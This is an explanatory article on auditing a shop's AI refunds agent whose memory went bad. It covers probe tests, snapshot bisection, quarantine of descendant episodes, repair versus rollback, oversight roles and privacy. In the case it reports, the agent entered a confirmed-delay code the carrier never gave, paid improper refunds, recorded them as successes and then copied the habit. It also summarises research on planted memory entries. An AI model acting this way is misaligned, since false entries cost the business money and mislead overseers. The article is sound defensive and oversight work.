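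The refunds manager, who answers for the agent, then signs three thresholds:

- The engineer switches memory off at once if any probe exposes another customer's details or contradicts a protected warning.
- An investigation starts if memory adds at least eight violations in 800 probes and a paired test gives p < 0.01.
- An investigation also starts if the agent solves at least 15 fewer of the 500 ordinary probes than it did with the last accepted snapshot.

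The manager signs them before launch because anyone who already has a bad result in hand can usually find a reason to excuse it.

### Day 60

The first full test is due after 12,000 new episodes, on day 60. The agent breaks a rule in 24 of the 800 probes when it can use its memory and in 6 when it can't. It fails 4 probes both ways, 20 only with memory, and 2 only without it.

The exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 22 probes on which the two runs differ. If memory made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fail on either side, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2, in either direction, is

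p = 2 × (231 + 22 + 1) / 2²² = 508 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.0001.

The three numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 20, 21 or 22 heads in 22 tosses. Memory has added a net 18 violations, so the result easily crosses the second threshold.

Many of the 20 probes are similar. This doesn't undermine the p-value, which only concerns whether this snapshot changes the agent's behaviour on these probes, but the similarity does limit what the shop can conclude about its customers. The net increase is 2.25 percentage points, though the probe set contains far more late requests than real traffic does.

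The engineer reads all 24 transcripts. The four probes that fail both with and without memory need a fix to the prompt or the base model. In 18 of the 20 that fail only with memory, the agent gives a refund after day 30 to a customer who blamed a late parcel.

*Remembering More, Risking More* separates how often a search brings up risky content from how often the agent acts on it. In this audit, the search returned an improper late refund in 29 of the 40 late-parcel probes, and the agent copied it in 18. A change of base model could turn the other 11 into violations, even if the memory stayed the same.

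### Searching the snapshots

The store was empty at launch and harmful by day 60, so it turned harmful at least once in that time. The engineer looks for the change with a binary search of the snapshots, which takes about six tests for 60 days because 2⁶ is 64. Each test uses only the 40 late-parcel probes, where the difference is large, and runs today's base model on the old store so that a model update can't affect the result.

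| Snapshot tested | Late-parcel probes failed (of 40) | Days still in question |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 1 | 31–60 |
| Day 45 | 14 | 31–45 |
| Day 37 | 0 | 38–45 |
| Day 41 | 9 | 38–41 |
| Day 39 | 1 | 40–41 |
| Day 40 | 9 | 40 |

This shows that the behaviour changed on day 40, but not that this was the first change. Suppose another bad episode had caused violations from day 12 to day 20, until newer episodes pushed it out of the search results. Day 30 would still have tested clean, and the engineer would never have looked at the earlier period. Halving fails this way whenever violations start and then stop.

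As a check, the engineer also tests the snapshots from days 10, 20 and 50 and finds 0, 1 and 16 failures. A short spell of failures between the tested days could still go undetected. Testing all 60 snapshots with 40 probes would take 2,400 runs instead of 240, which the shop could manage if it had reason to suspect such a spell. Using all 800 probes would take 48,000 runs.

In all nine probes that failed on the day-40 snapshot, the agent had retrieved the same new episode, about a refund request for a coffee grinder bought 36 days earlier. The shop's policy allows a late refund if the carrier confirms a delay. This customer said that the parcel had come late, and the agent entered the code for a confirmed delay without asking the carrier. The admission rule required a valid code, so the episode was stored as a success. When the engineer removed the episode from the day-40 snapshot, one probe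 failed instead of nine.

Replaying requests without a suspect memory doesn't always work this well. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find entries an attacker had planted. On a question-answering task with GPT-4o, replay alone cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 32%. Adding a search for memories that contradict similar ones cut it to zero, but only at one weighting of the two methods. At the neighbouring weightings, about a third of the attacks still worked.

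### Quarantine and retest

The log shows that 60 later episodes descend from the grinder episode, directly or through others. The engineer withdraws all 61 at once and sorts them afterwards. Zhao, Dai and colleagues recommend this order in *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) because descendants that stay in use can keep steering the agent. In the six existing memory systems they tested, which have no such withdrawal step, 70% to 94% of the affected entries were still available to the agent after a source entry became invalid.

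Most of the 60 descendants turn out to be harmless. The carrier's records show that 14 are refunds for delays it never confirmed, and the engineer puts the other 46 back. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share needing repair in a simulated supply-chain assistant, about a quarter of the conclusions that descended from a corrected fact. Accuracy on later questions was 90.7% when the outdated conclusions were left in place and 99.6% without them. Waiting longer to correct a fact also made things worse, because the assistant had drawn more conclusions from it by then.

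One episode and 14 descendants stay in quarantine. The engineer also changes the payment tool so that the tool itself checks the carrier's system for confirmation. Otherwise the agent could learn the same habit from the next customer who blames the post.

The agent then repeats the 800 probes with the repaired store and breaks a rule in seven. Three of those seven fail only with memory, while two other probes fail only without it. The agent therefore commits one more violation with memory than without it, although the margin of error still allows an increase of up to about 0.7 percentage points. The auditor also runs the 40 late-parcel probes from her own set, which the engineer has never seen, and one fails.

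### Repair or rollback

The alternative is to restore the snapshot from day 39. Because the shop still has it, the engineer can test it before anyone decides.

| Memory store | Violations in 800 probes | Ordinary probes solved (of 500) | Episodes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60, as found | 24 | 460 | 0 |
| Repaired | 7 | 459 | 15 |
| Restored to day 39 | 6 | 448 | 4,200 |
| No memory | 6 | 415 | 12,000 |

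Both remedies fix the violations, so the choice depends on what each one loses. After a rollback, the agent would solve 11 fewer of the 500 ordinary probes than after a repair. This difference could be chance, but if it is real, staff would get about seven more requests a day at first. Each costs $5, and the extra requests would fall to zero over three weeks as the agent relearns, so the total would be about $350. Any warning added since day 39 would also disappear unless somebody restored it by hand.

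The repair itself costs little, but if it failed and the agent repeated all 15 improper refunds, at an average of $40 each, the shop would lose $600. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the risk in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, which tested repair methods on 150 constructed failures, about a third of them in customer support. Their targeted repair produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases and kept every good memory, while wiping the store produced a correct answer in 40.7% and kept none. But when they ran the recovered requests again, 26.6% of the failures came back. At that rate, the shop's expected loss from a repair is about $160, and the manager chooses repair.

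A more harmful violation would change the answer. If each of the 15 cases had exposed a customer's bank details at a cost of $10,000, the expected loss from a repair would be about $40,000, and the shop should roll back.

The shop could also choose a more thorough repair. Combining the two rates from Wang and colleagues suggests that their targeted method produced a lasting fix in about 63% of cases. Letting a language model choose what to redo achieved 68%, and rerunning nearly every step achieved 78% but took about four times as many model calls as the targeted method. These results come from single runs on cases where the researchers had already identified the faulty memory, so the differences are only a rough guide.

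Targeted repair also stops working once too much of a store is bad. In tests by Tan and colleagues, it removed nearly all of the harm when planted entries made up 10% to 20% of the memory, but attacks succeeded 40% to 87% of the time when they made up about a quarter. The shop has 15 bad episodes among 12,000, but it is more cautious to compare them with the roughly 240 episodes about late parcels, because the agent reads those for such requests. The bad episodes make up about 6% of that group, still well below a quarter.

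As a condition of the repair, the manager requires the engineer to repeat the 40 late-parcel probes after 1,000 and 5,000 new episodes. If more than three fail, the shop will roll back.

If a rollback is needed, the engineer should restore the old memory store rather than tell the agent to disregard everything since day 39. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions about long conversations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% after a snapshot was restored and 2.3% when told to act as if the later events had never happened. A larger model might follow the instruction better. The paper's system lets users describe the version they want in words, but it picked the right one only 20% to 33% of the time, so the engineer should choose by date. The system also deletes all later versions after a rollback, but the shop should keep them as evidence of what went wrong.

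A restored agent also has no memory of refunds it paid after day 39. Ding and colleagues warn that agents can repeat payments after a rollback, because they write the repeated request slightly differently and the payment system treats it as new. The payment tool therefore has to check its own records for an earlier refund on the same order.

### The schedule after day 60

The grinder episode influenced refunds for 20 days before anyone noticed, so the shop adds a short test between the full ones.

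| Task | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test briefly | Every 2,000 new episodes | 40 late-parcel probes and the 12 warning probes, with and without memory | Engineer |
| Test fully | Every 12,000 new episodes | All 800 probes, reported by type of request | Auditor |
| Admit | Every closed request; exceptions wait for finance | Order date, amount and carrier's confirmation, checked by code | Refunds manager sets the rule |
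| Store as lessons | Anyone proposes to turn lesson-writing on | Probes with episodes only and with lessons | Refunds manager |
| Delete | The store outgrows its limit | Probes before and after, including all warning probes | Refunds manager; the owner of a warning can veto |
| Trace and quarantine | A crossed threshold or a bad refund found by finance | Retrieval log and replays | Engineer, without waiting for permission |
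| Repair or roll back | A confirmed cause | Test results and losses for both options | Refunds manager, after the auditor's written opinion |
| Refresh | A change in policy, products or tools | Episodes that record an old version | Refunds manager |
| Re-approve | A new base model, memory method or purpose | A full test and a list of unresolved problems | Company director |

The engineer can quarantine episodes alone, but returning them to the store takes a passed test.

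### Cost and independence

From the full test to the last retest, the investigation took about 3,600 runs of the agent, equal to 12 days of ordinary traffic. At ten cents each, the runs cost $360. Staff time costs more, since staff must read transcripts and check 60 descendants against the carrier's records. The total is probably higher than the $600 the shop lost in improper refunds, so a small shop might reasonably settle for stricter code in the payment tool and a monthly sample of refunds. The full programme makes more sense for agents that can do expensive or irreversible damage.

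The auditor needs more than the transcripts, because the effects of a bad memory can look like a fault in the model. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) examined 64 cases of harm from a planted memory, and the session logs alone pointed to the wrong cause. The shop's auditor therefore has her own access to the snapshots and the retrieval log, and she can run the agent with its memory switched off.

She also works out each result herself. Ding and colleagues applied this principle in a pilot test of memory systems. Their checking program recalculates every verdict and ignores what the system reports about its own conduct. Checking independently is harder when the shop rents its memory from the company that supplies the agent, because that company controls the logs.

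### Privacy and shared memory

Stored episodes contain names, addresses and purchases, and daily snapshots multiply the copies. If a customer asks the shop on day 60 to delete her data, her first request to the agent may be in 60 snapshots, the search index, the retrieval log and several later episodes that quote it. Ding and colleagues point out that a log nobody can alter is excellent for audits but makes such a deletion impossible. The shop could replace personal details with codes before storing an episode, keep the key elsewhere, and delete the customer's entry from the key on request. This will miss details she mentioned in passing, so the shop should also set an expiry date for old snapshots.

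Customers may not know that the memory exists. The survey by Ding and colleagues cites an audit of 2,050 entries from real memory systems, which had created 96% of the entries without the user asking.

All of these decisions are harder when several agents share a store. Suppose the shop's delivery and complaints agents read the same episodes as the refunds agent. The grinder episode might teach the complaints agent to promise late refunds, and probes of the refunds agent would not reveal this. Rolling back to day 39 would also erase three weeks of what the other two agents had learned. Each agent therefore needs its own probes on the shared store, and each episode should record which agent wrote it and which agents may read it. The engineer could then withdraw one agent's episodes and leave the rest.

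### Two published designs

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, from March 2026, proposes a design called SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory), which stops an agent from changing its own memory directly. A separate program checks each proposed entry and rejects it if it contradicts a protected set of core facts. When the agent searches its memory, the same program filters out entries that are stale, have no trusted source or belong to someone else. The design also keeps an unalterable log of raw observations, and the program periodically corrects the working memory against it.

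The write check would probably have admitted the grinder episode. "Refunded because of a confirmed delay" doesn't contradict a policy that allows refunds for confirmed delays. The filter for stale entries wouldn't have helped either, because the agent kept using the episode. Comparing the episode with the raw log would have been more likely to catch the error, since the log would show that only the customer had mentioned a delay.

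SSGM includes a mathematical argument that errors can build up only between two corrections, however long the agent runs. The argument assumes that each correction returns the memory close to the truth, which is the hard part. The design is purely conceptual, and the paper presents its predictions as hypotheses for others to test. It also acknowledges that the checks would slow the agent down and that a strict gate might reject a real change, such as a customer's new address. The shop's plan divides powers in the same way but relies more on testing what the agent does.

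The survey by Ding and colleagues shows that little research supports the later steps of such a plan. Of the 435 works it covers, 88 deal with auditing, meaning reconstructing which records led to an action, and 27 offer any form of rollback. Those 27 include methods for restoring a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task and, most rarely, reversing an outside effect such as a payment. None of the 27 reports how often recovery worked or what resources it took. Wang and colleagues report both, but only for constructed failures.

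The shop's 800 probes include no expired approvals or deletion requests, so the auditor should add some. The survey's pilot test includes both in a refund scenario, which involves a chat message meant to redirect the money, an expired approval, and a customer's request to delete a stored card. Across this and two other realistic scenarios, three systems that stored plain text met four of nine requirements, and one that stored extracted facts met two. A reference program built on the test's own rules met all nine, which shows only that the requirements are achievable.

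### Tested parts and borrowed parts

The best-tested part of the plan is the day-60 comparison, which researchers have run on office assistants and on agents that keep their memory in files. They have tested tracing and targeted repair on planted attacks and constructed failures, and snapshot restoration on questions about conversations and summaries of them. None of this evidence shows how well these methods work on mistakes an agent has picked up from its own customers.

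Several other parts of the audit come from case-based reasoning, including protecting a memory if no other covers the same problem, checking the episodes furthest from a verified one first, and watching whether new requests still resemble stored ones. These ideas worked on problems such as house prices and travel routes, but nobody seems to have tested them on a language-model agent.

Halving is an old method for finding the change that broke a computer program, but its use on an agent's memory also appears to be untested. No research supports the thresholds. The shop's manager decided that eight extra violations in 800 probes was an unacceptable increase.
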